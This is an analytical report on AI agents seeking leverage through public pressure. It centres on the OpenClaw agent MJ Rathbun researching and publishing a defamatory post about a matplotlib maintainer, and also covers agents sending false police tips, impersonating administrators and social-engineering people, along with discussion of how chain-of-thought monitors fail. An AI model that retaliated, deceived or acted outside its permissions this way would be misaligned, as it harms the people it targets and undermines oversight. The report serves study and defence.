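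Matplotlib is a Python library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Volunteers maintain it, and anyone can propose a change to its code through a "pull request". After a surge of poor contributions from AI tools, the maintainers required a human who understood the change to vouch for any new code. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026), which compares the AI policies of several open-source projects, found that only matplotlib explicitly prohibited agent accounts and set out consequences.

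The agent called itself MJ Rathbun. It ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run language models as agents on their own computers with little supervision. One of the maintainers, Scott Shambaugh, had found a small way to speed up the library and written it up as a practice task for new contributors. The agent did the task and opened a pull request. On 11 February, Shambaugh closed the pull request because the task was meant for humans.

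Shambaugh describes what happened next in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) and three follow-up posts. The agent looked through his past contributions, searched the internet for personal information, and published a post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The post accused him of prejudice, claimed he had closed the request because he felt threatened by AI, and presented invented details as fact. The agent then linked to the post in a comment on the closed request. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the end of the comment: "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib."

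A second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), reads like a work report. It has a section headed "Counterattack" and lists the agent's search commands under the label "Research the target". Its main complaint is that the project accepted a 25% speed-up from Shambaugh but refused the agent's 36%. It lists four lessons: that some people will block AI contributions regardless of merit, that "research is weaponizable", that blog posts leave a permanent record of bad behaviour, and that one should fight back. The agent planned to watch whether Shambaugh responded "or doubles down", and to consider appealing to the other maintainers.

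The agent's apology is also dated 11 February. In the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* (2026), the agent wrote that it had been "personal and unfair", that maintainers have good reasons for their rules, and that it should have asked for clarification. But the attack stayed online, and the agent kept submitting code to other projects.

Shambaugh worked out from the agent's public activity that it had run day and night for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and had published the attack eight hours in.

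### The operator's account

About six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. They called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had told the agent to find and fix bugs, and to blog often about its work so they could read that instead of getting messages. When it reported a comment from a maintainer, they usually replied something like "you respond, dont ask me". They also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

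The operator denied telling the agent to attack Shambaugh and said they had not read the post before it went up. Between those two denials, their statement says "I did tell it what to say", which is probably missing a "not". The only guidance they report giving about the incident came after people criticised the agent, when they wrote "you should act more professional". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's apology to Shambaugh, which was conditional on the experiment having "personally harmed" him.

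Shambaugh published the agent's personality file, which OpenClaw calls SOUL.md. An OpenClaw agent starts each session without memories and reads files like this one, which define its identity. This file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, call things out and champion free speech. One line began "Don't stand down. If you're right, you're right!" Its "Only Real Rule" was not to be an asshole or leak private information, and everything else was "fair game".

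The file does not mention retaliation or maintainers. The agent could also edit the file, and the operator did not know when the lines about standing down and free speech first appeared, so the agent may have written some of its own instructions.

### Whose idea was it?

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted autonomously, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent.

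Much of his evidence counts against the explanation that a human was posing as the agent. The agent researched and wrote two long posts faster than a person could have, in prose with the usual marks of AI writing, during a stretch of activity that left no time for sleep. But this evidence does little to distinguish between the other two explanations, because the public record would have been the same if an operator had typed "hit back at him" and gone to bed.

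The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if the operator had wanted to cause trouble. The attack also stayed online after the apology, which suggests that nobody was paying much attention. But the operator is anonymous, had a reason to play down their part, and could have made up the personality file. Willison thought that the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do by itself, but noted that it would also be trivial to prompt one to do it.

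*Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collects incidents from public posts, makes a stronger claim, attributing the attack to "strategic misalignment, rather than malicious prompting". But the public has no logs of what the operator told the agent, so ruling out a malicious prompt depends largely on trusting the operator's account. Shambaugh's 75% seems about right, and a much higher figure would be hard to defend.

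Even if the agent acted autonomously, the attack would only partly count as unprompted discovery. The operator had given the agent a blog and told it to document its dealings on GitHub (the site that hosts matplotlib's code) and to respond without asking. The combative tone came from the file. The agent itself seems to have added the idea of researching the person who refused it and publishing a case against his character.

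### Pressure, or a familiar kind of complaint?

In the terms used for the hospital, Shambaugh was the counterpart, and the third-party audience was anyone who might read the post, including the other maintainers. The agent was trying to get its code accepted. The attack was instrumental influence only if the agent published it so that public disapproval might get the decision reversed.

Some of the agent's actions fit that aim. It made sure Shambaugh saw the post by linking to it on the closed request, and planned to watch how he reacted. If he held firm, the agent might go to people who could overrule him.

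The agent never offered to take the post down if Shambaugh accepted the code. Damage to someone's reputation gives leverage only if a settlement would end it, and *Two Hours of War* lists making the attack "a permanent public record" among the things the agent had done. The agent also attacked Shambaugh before trying the obvious way to reverse his decision, which was to ask another maintainer. By the end of its report, it was planning to document future incidents and "build a case for AI contributor rights", which has little to do with getting one speed-up accepted.

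Permanence could make sense for an agent that expected many more refusals. Like the chain store that fights early rivals, it might want other maintainers to learn that refusing it is unpleasant. The line about future incidents is the only hint of such a plan.

Imitation explains more of the details. mike_hearn, a commenter on the technology forum Hacker News, argued that the agent was copying a common human behavior. For instance, when maintainers closed requests to add a code of conduct, the requesters commonly published posts accusing them of prejudice. Such posts are usually permanent, offer no deal, and turn a small dispute into a matter of principle. The agent's post has all of these features and also uses stock phrases such as "Let that sink in."

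The two explanations can both be partly true, as with the invented supplier quotes in Vending-Bench. People who write angry posts after a rejection often want to reverse the decision and to be seen as wronged, and text that imitates such posts will show signs of both motives. Most likely, the agent reproduced a familiar kind of complaint and adapted it to the person who had rejected the agent. There is little evidence that it had worked out a plan to gain leverage.

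The apology doesn't show whether the agent was seeking leverage when it wrote the post. An agent that used influence only while it helped would stop once the post had plainly failed. But people who write angry posts often apologise too, and the operator's remark about acting more professionally could also have prompted the apology.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by rerunning the case with one fact changed, as suggested earlier for the hospital's agent. In the altered version, the project might be about to shut down for good, so nobody could reverse the decision. If the agent published an attack in 30 of 50 original runs but only 3 of 50 altered runs, it was probably trying to get its code accepted. If it still published one in 28 of the altered runs, it probably wasn't.

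Anthropic used this method in September 2026, after Claude models had taken harmful actions during cybersecurity exercises. Its researchers changed part of one transcript so that the model had less reason to doubt that the situation was real. Even then, Claude Mythos 5 took offensive steps, so a mistaken belief that it was in a simulation could not fully explain what it had done. Nobody can use the method on MJ Rathbun because the operator deleted the virtual machine and the server it ran on, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted* (2026).

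### Did it work?

Matplotlib never accepted the code. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile and depended too much on the machine, so they would not have accepted it from a human either. In his first post, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Report 6870* (2026), Shambaugh called the attack "ineffectual".

The agent did better with the public. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with it, generally where someone had linked directly to its blog and readers had not seen his account or the original discussion. This is an informal estimate based on people who chose to comment, some of whom may already have disliked the project's policy. Still, it suggests that the agent persuaded some readers but gained nothing from doing so.

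Shambaugh was a poor target for this kind of pressure. Giving in would not have removed the post, and would have meant breaking a published policy in front of everyone watching by then. A project that expects a steady stream of agents has good reason not to reward the first one that attacks a maintainer. He was also unusually well prepared. He knew that the author was an AI rather than an obsessive stranger who might come to his house, he had already removed his personal details from data brokers' lists, and he had time to reply the same day.

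He thinks the same attack would work today "against the right person". The freelance translator who would give up $500 to avoid bad reviews could be such a person, provided the attacker offered to stop.

### Agents that reached outsiders for other reasons

An agent can harm a stranger's reputation without any strategy of its own. For *Agents of Chaos*, a research project from February 2026, Bau Lab (2026) ran six OpenClaw agents that had persistent memory and could contact people without approval for each action. In the project's eleventh case study, an agent called Ash, which ran on the Kimi K2.5 model, spread a defamatory claim because an impostor asked it to. The impostor used Ash's reach for their own purpose, and Ash was not trying to get anything from the person it defamed.

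The same agent, Ash, consistently refused more than 14 variants of prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the material an agent reads. But somebody posing as a manager could get the hospital's agent to spread a false story about the insurer, and to the insurer this would look just like a pressure campaign by the hospital.

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed an even more aimless case. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages when it came to a police page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and filled in the tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model claimed to recall "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained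 no description. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, enter personal data or buy anything, but its instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. The model was not bargaining with anyone and had nothing to gain, so it was not seeking leverage. The incident shows that an agent may send outsiders a false message simply because a form is available. A false post during a contract dispute is therefore weaker evidence of strategy than it looks, since some agents would write false things even with nothing to gain.

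Two other cases that came to light in 2026 involved false identities. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while they worked on their tasks. They made some of their edits while posing as an administrator, using a username that replaced one Latin letter with a nearly identical Cyrillic one. In cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents invented human identities and used them to trick people into giving access or information, a practice called social engineering. The agents in both cases deceived people to get on with a task, and Moody reports no attempt to turn the public against anyone. But an agent inventing complaints about an insurer would also need to pose as several people.

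### Twenty thousand letters to a regulator

The purpose is clearer when humans run the campaign. In June 2025, the board that regulates air quality around Los Angeles voted 7–5 against rules meant to shift sales from gas heaters to electric ones. The board had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while its agenda items usually attract fewer than ten comments. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times report, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for such campaigns. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company.

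The structure closely resembles that of the hospital's dispute. Klink wanted something from the board, and the board received emails indicating that the public would be angry if it refused. He also explained his purpose publicly, saying in a sponsored article that the volume of email had made "a massive difference in turning the tide" (quoted in Takemura, *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*).

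It is unclear how much of that public opinion was real. Staff at the agency wrote to 172 of the supposed senders and got five replies. Two people confirmed their letters and three knew nothing about theirs. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of unauthorised letters could be from about 15% to 95%, or roughly 3,000 to 19,000 letters. Other bad signs included an email thanking the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written.

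Whether the campaign used AI is also disputed. CiviClick's chief executive said the company did not use it, though it offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. A campaigner from the Sierra Club, which supported the rules, told Takemura he was highly skeptical of that denial.

CiviClick says it contacted more than half a million people from its database. If every letter was genuine, about 4% of those people wrote in, which is not an absurd rate for people who had taken part in campaigns before. In that case, a good mailing list would have solved the attention problem, and using AI to write the letters would have saved the company only some of the work.

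The emails may not have decided the vote. Almost 40 local governments and 100 business and community groups also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had warned the board that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. But the rules would have passed if two of the seven members who voted against them had voted the other way, so the emails could have decided the vote by swaying very few people.

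### What incident reports can show

The matplotlib case shows that a personal attack can come from an agent's account in a dispute over the agent's work, but it gives almost no indication of how often this happens. Suppose that maintainers rejected 100,000 contributions from agents in 2026 and that the public heard of one resulting attack. The rate would be 1 in 100,000 if the public hears of every such attack, but 1 in 1,000 if it hears of only one in a hundred. Nobody knows how many contributions were rejected or what share of attacks becomes public. In November 2026, the researcher J. Nathan Matias (2026) was still asking on social media whether anyone was collecting examples of agents used for harassment.

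The number of reports is also a poor guide. The AI Incident Database lists six reports for the matplotlib case, but at least three are Shambaugh's own posts, and the database words its entry as an allegation. Press coverage can add errors. The technology site Ars Technica published a story about the attack with quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up, then withdrew the story and admitted the mistake.

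An agent's motives are even harder to establish. Incident reports mostly record what an agent did, and its own explanation is not independent evidence. On a single day, MJ Rathbun presented the attack as a justified counterattack in one post and called it unfair in another. Later it wrote that its operator had told it to stop arguing with maintainers, but also that it had deployed itself and given itself that advice. None of these statements necessarily describes what caused the attack. Investigators and anyone trying to hold the operator liable would need the agent's full logs.

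Failed attacks are also more likely to be reported than successful ones. Shambaugh refused, wrote about it, and had an audience. A maintainer who accepted mediocre code to avoid a similar attack would have little reason to tell anyone, and the project's public record would show only a contribution that passed review.

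## Tests and monitoring that would catch it

Before releasing an agent, a developer can run the same negotiation hundreds of times with one fact changed, which nobody can do with the matplotlib case.

### A two-by-two test

The two most important facts to vary are whether the agent can reach an audience and whether that audience's opinion affects the agent's payoff. Varying both gives four versions of the hospital's negotiation. In two versions, the agent can post on the hospital's accounts and write to patients, and in the other two, those accounts are down for maintenance. In one version of each pair, the agent reads in its briefing that members can still switch insurer for next year. In the other, it reads that switching has closed and that complaints have never changed the insurer's offers. Everything else stays the same, including the goal and a refusal in November.

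If an agent influences people only when doing so helps it, it should send more messages about the dispute when public opinion can improve its result. The table gives invented results for 200 runs of each version.

| Can the agent reach patients? | Does their opinion affect the insurer? | Runs with a public message about the dispute | Runs with invented complaints sent to the insurer | Hospital's average share |
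|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 64 (32%) | 6 | 53.2 |
| Yes | No | 18 (9%) | 4 | 50.0 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 24 | 50.0 |
| No | No | 0 | 3 | 50.0 |

The gap of 23 percentage points between the first two rows (95% confidence interval about 15 to 31) is the sign of instrumental influence. The 9% in the second row must have some other cause, since the agent gains nothing by posting there.

The runs without access to patients provide a baseline for estimating how much messages raise the hospital's share. When opinion matters, access raises that share by an average of 3.2. Only 32% of the runs with access in that condition included a message, so runs with a message gained about 3.2/0.32, or 10, on average. Comparing runs that had a message with runs that didn't could give the wrong answer, because the agent might post only when talks are going badly. The calculation also requires that the insurer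 not know which agents have access, because an insurer that knew might raise its offer out of fear before anyone had posted anything.

The third row also picks up a different tactic. When the agent couldn't make patients angry, it sometimes told the insurer that they were. A test that counted only public messages would have missed this.

The test measures what the agent tries to do, not how persuasive it is. The people counting the messages should not know which version each one comes from, because they might otherwise mistake an ordinary notice about parking for part of a campaign.

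### Copying and hints

In the 18 runs in the second row, the agent may just be imitating the complaints that hospitals publish when an insurer turns them down. To check, the developer can test the agent when it has nothing left to win. The insurer refuses and closes its business in the state, and the agent's only remaining job is to send out the week's announcements. Suppose the agent still publishes a complaint in 16 of 200 runs, or 8%. That is close to the 9% in the second row, which suggests that a refusal sometimes prompts a complaint even when the agent has nothing to gain. The agent also has to believe that this was its last negotiation. Otherwise it might complain to deter the next insurer from refusing, as the chain store fights early rivals to deter later ones.

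Imitation could also produce part of the 23-point gap. Real hospitals have good reason to campaign around open enrollment, so an agent that copied them would copy their timing too. Repeating the test with an invented trade would show how much of the gap comes from imitation. For example, a guild of lamplighters could bargain with an oil merchant whose customers can buy elsewhere in some runs but not in others. If the gap stays near 23 points, the agent is probably working from the payoffs. If it shrinks to 5, familiarity with hospital disputes probably explains most of it, although the agent may also find the invented trade harder to understand.

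The developer needs to compare runs that word the goal differently. Suppose the agent posts public messages in 32% of runs when told to "get the highest rates you can", in 50% when "whatever it takes" is added, and in 98% when told to "put public pressure on the insurer". The rise from 32% to 50% is the effect of the hint. The runs with the explicit instruction confirm that the agent can use the accounts, and they let the developer check that the simulated insurer responds. Without that check, a result of zero might only mean that the tactic could never have worked, as with the inbox in Vending-Bench that sent automatic replies. The developer can also forbid the agent to discuss the talks in public, so that any public message about them is disobedience, whatever the motive.

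To check whether the behavior came from reward, the developer can run the test on copies of the model saved at different stages of training and see whether the gap widens.

### What a result of zero would mean

If the agent sends no public messages in 200 runs, it could still send them in as many as about 1.5% of negotiations, or 150 out of 10,000 real ones. If it sent them in 1 in 1,000 negotiations, 200 runs would miss the behavior 82% of the time, and the developer would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Simulated negotiations are cheap enough to run that many, but published experiments on bargaining agents have usually been much smaller.

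A model may also behave better because it suspects it is being tested. Partly for this reason, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for one of its strongest models, warns that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not show that the model is reliable elsewhere. OpenAI also measures how often the model's reasoning mentions how it will be graded or monitored. A developer could do the same here and report the 23-point gap separately for runs with and without such remarks. Using documents from real contract talks would also help, because they contain the dull and contradictory details that invented cases usually lack.

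### Signals from a working agent

Nobody can rerun a live negotiation, so after release the evidence has to come from records. The operator has the agent's files, inbox and accounts. The model provider processes the prompts and tool calls that go through its model. The platform that carries a message can see which account sent it and how people react.

The most basic record is a log of every message the agent sends to anyone outside the negotiation. It would contain the November post, the letters to patients and any email to a reporter. It would miss offers written to look reasonable to patients, because those go only to the insurer. The log should also include anything the agent tells the insurer about public opinion, which would catch invented complaints. Only the operator is likely to have the full log. A model provider sees only what passes through its own model, and an operator may use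 several models, as MJ Rathbun's operator did. A platform sees only what is posted on it.

The timing of messages adds information that their content doesn't. Suppose the agent mentions the insurer in 40 public messages over a year, and 30 of them go out within a day of a rejected offer. If such days make up 10% of the year, only about 4 messages would fall there by chance. An agent seeking leverage would produce this pattern, but so would a good press officer, because a rejected offer is news. The hospital could compare the agent's pattern with its own staff's in earlier disputes. Timing is a poor guide near a deadline, when everybody posts more, and it misses a campaign that runs steadily for months. A platform can't run this check alone, because it requires the dates of private offers as well as the messages.

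An agent's searches about named people can give early warning of a public attack. The operator and the model provider can both see these searches if the agent makes them through a tool. Monitoring the matplotlib agent's searches, for instance, could have raised an alert before the attack was published. An agent negotiating a hospital rate has good reason to look up the insurer's negotiator and her job title, but a search for her home address or old social media posts has no obvious use in setting the rate. Monitoring searches misses campaigns that attack no one in particular, and cases where the damaging material is already in the agent's files, as in Anthropic's exposure scenario.

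A monitor can also compare the agent's public statements with its private information. If the agent posts that the insurer has refused to negotiate, and its inbox contains an offer from that morning of a 4% rise, the post is false and the agent had the evidence to know it. The monitor can likewise check the complaints the agent describes to the insurer against the hospital's call records. A separate model should do the checking, because the models in the Old Bailey experiment were bad at recognising their own fabrications. The comparison misses posts that are true but chosen to frighten people. Platforms can't make the comparison because they don't have the inbox, though the insurer can dispute claims about itself.

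### How much the agent's reasoning reveals

All of these signals concern what the agent does. The best direct evidence of why, and the clearest way to tell planning from imitation, would be its chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes before it acts. For example, an agent might write that angry members will leave the insurer, so a post would lead the insurer to raise its offer.

But the evidence from models' reasoning is getting weaker. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less informative to a monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the model is "less likely to include incriminating information". *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes similar concerns from Anthropic about its most powerful models. Google DeepMind called monitoring Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging compared to past models",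 though it still found the reasoning readable and informative.

The change may matter less for a bargaining agent than it sounds. OpenAI's findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This difference may reflect better conduct, but if the monitor relied partly on the reasoning, less informative reasoning could explain some of it.

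Davies and Bearman argue that monitoring an agent's written reasoning depends on five conditions. The model has to need written reasoning for hard tasks, the text has to be readable, and it has to reflect the computation that produced the answer. A monitor also has to be able to spot harmful behaviour in the text, and to do so better than it could from the agent's actions alone. Their audit of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind found that at least one company has reported on each condition, but none reports on all five. The companies also measure these conditions differently, so an operator can't directly compare their models to find the one that is easiest to monitor.

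Even honest reasoning is of little use to a monitor that can't judge it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, had three OpenAI models judge another model's analyses of security flaws in code. The judges had the code, the full reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. They graded 42% of the main model's analyses correctly, while a rule that called every analysis correct would have scored 53%. Across three models, they caught only 4 of 34 wrong analyses. Two human reviewers agreed with each other much more often than the judges agreed with either of them, so the material contained usable information.

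In a second study by Li and colleagues, a monitor correctly identified the cases in which a hint from an authority had changed a model's answer. But a simple rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the result doesn't show that reading the model's reasoning helped. A hospital should check its own monitor with and without access to the reasoning. If the monitor catches 80 of 100 campaigns from the agent's actions alone and 82 when it can also read the reasoning, the reasoning has added very little.

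Finding 100 known campaigns for such a check is hard, because the test measures a rate across many runs and not the motive in any one. In the invented results above, the agent posted in 64 runs where public opinion could help it, and would probably have posted in about 18 of them anyway. That leaves about 46 in which it posted to gain leverage, but nobody can tell which ones they are. Developers could instead use runs in which they instructed the agent to campaign, since the motive is then certain. But an agent following an instruction may reason quite differently from one that found the tactic itself, and will probably mention the instruction.

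Access to a model's reasoning is also uneven. Model providers hold the raw text and often release only a summary, which Li and colleagues note can remove hesitations and add false coherence. Operators who run an open-weight model on their own computers can read all of it. Davies and Bearman want providers to give qualified outsiders access to the raw text, and note that several companies have already shared it with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They also warn against penalising particular content in the reasoning during training, since a model may then learn to leave out its intentions while still acting on them. If a developer's monitor finds an agent planning a campaign, training the agent until the monitor stops flagging it would therefore be a bad response.

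Providers have begun to monitor the agents their customers run. OpenAI says it monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, with a system modelled on the one it uses for its own staff. Such a system could catch an agent that posed as a nurse. A truthful post would be harder to flag, because the provider doesn't know whether the hospital's board approved a campaign.

### Nine true alerts in 209

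Suppose a company monitors 10,000 negotiations and an agent runs an unauthorised public campaign in 10 of them. The company's monitor detects 90% of real campaigns and raises a false alarm in 2% of ordinary negotiations. It would flag 9 of the campaigns and about 200 of the other 9,990 negotiations, so only about one alert in 23 would be real.

Catching all 10 campaigns would add only one true alert, while cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would remove about 180 false ones, so the company should focus on reducing false alarms. It could require two signals before raising an alert, such as an unusual message and a false claim in it. If the second signal were as accurate as the first and their errors were unrelated, there would be about 8 true alerts and 4 false ones. But errors are seldom unrelated. For example, an ordinary press release during a tense week could set off both the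 message log and the timing check.

A single hospital with 10 negotiations a year would have a false alarm about once every five years, which is no burden. It would see a real campaign only about once a century, so it would have almost no chance to learn what one looks like. The model provider, or a company that sells bargaining agents to thousands of hospitals, is more likely to see enough cases to improve a monitor.

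Even 209 alerts are manageable for a large company. At 20 minutes each, a reviewer would need about 70 hours to check them all. The bigger problem is that a monitor for outgoing messages raises its alert after the post is already public, when it may be too late to delete it.

### Approval before posting

The alternative is to require a person's approval before the agent posts anything about the dispute. The approver only has to decide whether the hospital wants to say this in public, not work out the agent's motive or estimate how rare campaigns are. In *Acting with AI*, a paper on legal liability for agents, Yao (2026) proposes such approval for any action that is irreversible, affects third parties, involves a lot of money or has legal consequences. The agent would describe the planned act and wait for confirmation.

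Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex already ask for approval before some technical steps, including certain commands and network requests. Yao points out that a system can guard against risks to a computer without guarding against risks to a person's reputation. A permission screen that the operator sees only when installing the agent also does little once the agent has been acting by itself for weeks.

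The time approval takes depends on which messages need it. Suppose the hospital's agent sends 2,000 messages a month, mostly appointment reminders. At three minutes each, approving all of them would take 100 hours, so the agent would save the hospital little work. If reminders built from an approved template go out without individual approval and a person approves only the other 60 messages, the work takes three hours. This also avoids relying on a second model to identify which messages are about the dispute.

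Conversations are harder to handle. A patient who asks at nine in the evening whether her surgeon will still be in the network wants an answer then, and an agent that has to wait until morning for approval loses one of its main advantages over the press office. The hospital can approve a few standard answers in advance, but they won't fit every question. Nobody will read all forty thousand personal letters, so the hospital would have to approve one text and let the agent fill in only names and dates.

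Approval can also become a formality. Yao warns that people may get used to confirmation prompts, and someone who has approved 500 harmless drafts will probably read the next one less carefully. The approver may also want the campaign. A finance director whose bonus depends on the contract could gladly approve the November post. The agent would then have a mandate, since the hospital would have chosen to go public, but patients would be just as alarmed.

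Requiring approval also gives the hospital a record of every draft. If the agent writes an attack on the insurer and a manager rejects it, the hospital learns what its agent tries to do in real negotiations without anyone being harmed. The developer could compare how often this happens with the rate in its tests. A much higher rate in real use would suggest that the agent behaved better in the tests because it recognised them, or that the tests left out something important.

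Approval of public posts doesn't cover what the agent tells the insurer, so invented complaints still need a check against the hospital's records.

### Records for deciding who is at fault

If a campaign harms someone, a court will want to know whether the operator asked for it. Yao suggests four questions that investigators could answer from a complete, timestamped log of instructions, outputs, tool calls, reasoning and approvals. Did a person set an overall goal? Does a chain of stated sub-goals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step? Was the step within the agent's permissions? Did it cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation?

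For the November post, the hospital did set a goal of getting the highest rates possible. If the log shows the agent planning the post to worry the insurer, the log also connects that goal to the post. The permissions are less clear, because the hospital let the agent post routine announcements and never said whether a statement about the talks counted as one. The post affected third parties, and nobody confirmed it before it went out. Yao would treat this as an unauthorised means to an authorised end, as when an independent contractor chooses a harmful method. Responsibility would then fall mainly on whoever gave the agent such wide powers without limits, which could be the company that built it or the hospital that connected it to its accounts.

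Now suppose the agent attacked the insurer after the talks had ended for good, and nothing in the log linked the attack to the rate. Yao compares this to an employee who abandons the job to pursue something else. The user's responsibility would end there, and the developer would be responsible for a defective design. The two-by-two test distinguishes influence that serves the goal from a complaint that serves no purpose, so its result could also affect who is liable.

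This relies heavily on the log. The chain of sub-goals comes partly from the agent's stated reasoning, which has the weaknesses just described, so the order of searches, drafts and offers may be better evidence. The party most likely to be liable also usually controls the records. Yao proposes that logs be tamper-evident and that courts hold missing or selective records against whoever was responsible for keeping them. That rule would count against the operator who deleted MJ Rathbun's machine.

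No court has tested the scheme, which relies on American tort law. A California law, AB 316, already settles one part of the question by preventing anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability just by arguing that the system acted autonomously.

### Platforms, identities and lobbying rules

Everything so far depends on an operator or provider that wants to know. Outsiders have less information but also less reason to look away.

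Social media platforms have long removed networks of accounts that pretend to be independent. They can see connections between accounts that readers can't, so a platform is well placed to notice that thirty accounts posing as worried nurses belong to one customer. But it can't see the private talks, so it would not know why the accounts existed. It also would have no grounds to remove a single post from the hospital's real account, because that post breaks no rule about fake identities.

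Identity checks make such networks harder to set up. Gatta and colleagues note that ordinary platforms can keep records, suspend users and ask for business credentials or a verified means of payment. Markets that let anyone create an identity for an agent usually lack these controls, and software can now create and coordinate those identities automatically. Requiring every account to trace back to a person or company would help investigators more than labeling accounts as agents, because they would know whose negotiation to examine.

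Lobbying law covers very little of this. The main US federal statute, the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, requires paid lobbyists who contact federal officials to register and report on their work. It does not cover appeals to the public to write in, or contact with regional bodies such as the board that received 20,000 emails about gas heaters. A dispute between a hospital and an insurer may involve no official at all. If the sponsor of any paid letter-writing campaign had to identify itself, the board would have known who was behind those emails, whether or not AI wrote them.

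### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act has relevant rules on disclosure and manipulation. They also apply to providers outside Europe if people in the EU use their systems' output, so suppose the dispute is between a clinic and an insurer in Spain.

The EU AI Act's disclosure rules have applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, providers must design systems that interact directly with people, including agents, so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The law firm William Fry lists bots on social networks among the Commission's examples. *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*, guidance from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives a clear label on an email as one acceptable method. Neither a line in the terms of service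 nor the statement "I am a digital assistant" is enough. An agent that chatted with patients while posing as a nurse would clearly not comply.

This duty covers two-way exchanges, so it would not apply to a one-way post. Another rule might apply, because it requires operators to label AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, which include public health and consumer safety. A post about patients losing their doctors seems likely to qualify. But the rule exempts text that a person has properly reviewed and taken responsibility for, and a spell-check does not count as review. So under the approval system described above, if a manager at the clinic reads the agent's post carefully and approves it, the clinic no longer has to tell readers that AI wrote it.

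Providers must also put machine-readable marks in generated content. Systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, so the duty now covers them too. Fines for breaking the transparency rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. In July, the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) settled the text of detailed guidelines. The guidelines apply only after formal adoption in every official language, but the legal duties don't depend on that adoption.

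An AI label may not weaken a campaign much, since the chatbots in Hause Lin's election study persuaded people who knew they were talking to AI. The Act also doesn't require the agent to say that its operator is negotiating, which is probably what a patient would most want to know.

The ban on manipulation is stricter but narrower. It has applied since February 2025, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) dates enforcement from 2 August 2026. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the ban covers selling, deploying or using an AI system that employs subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by seriously impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The resulting behaviour must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably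 likely to. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban is especially relevant to bargaining agents because it can apply when the harm falls on someone other than the person deceived, and when nobody intended the manipulation. The Commission says the ban can cover techniques that a system learned from its training data or adopted because they improved its performance. An operator therefore could not defend a deceptive campaign just by showing that the agent devised it.

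The requirement of significant harm will still exclude most campaigns. If an agent falsely announced that the insurer had stopped paying for cancer treatment, and patients put off chemotherapy because of it, the ban could well apply. A few hundred annoyed phone calls would be much less likely to qualify as significant harm. A truthful post that frightened people would probably fall outside the ban too, and the Commission says the prohibitions should be interpreted narrowly.

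National authorities enforce both sets of rules for most systems. The Commission's AI Office takes over when one company provides both the model and the system built on it, or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The Office has opened a tool for complaints about the providers it supervises. A patient or an insurer could report a campaign there, but only if they suspected that an agent was behind it.
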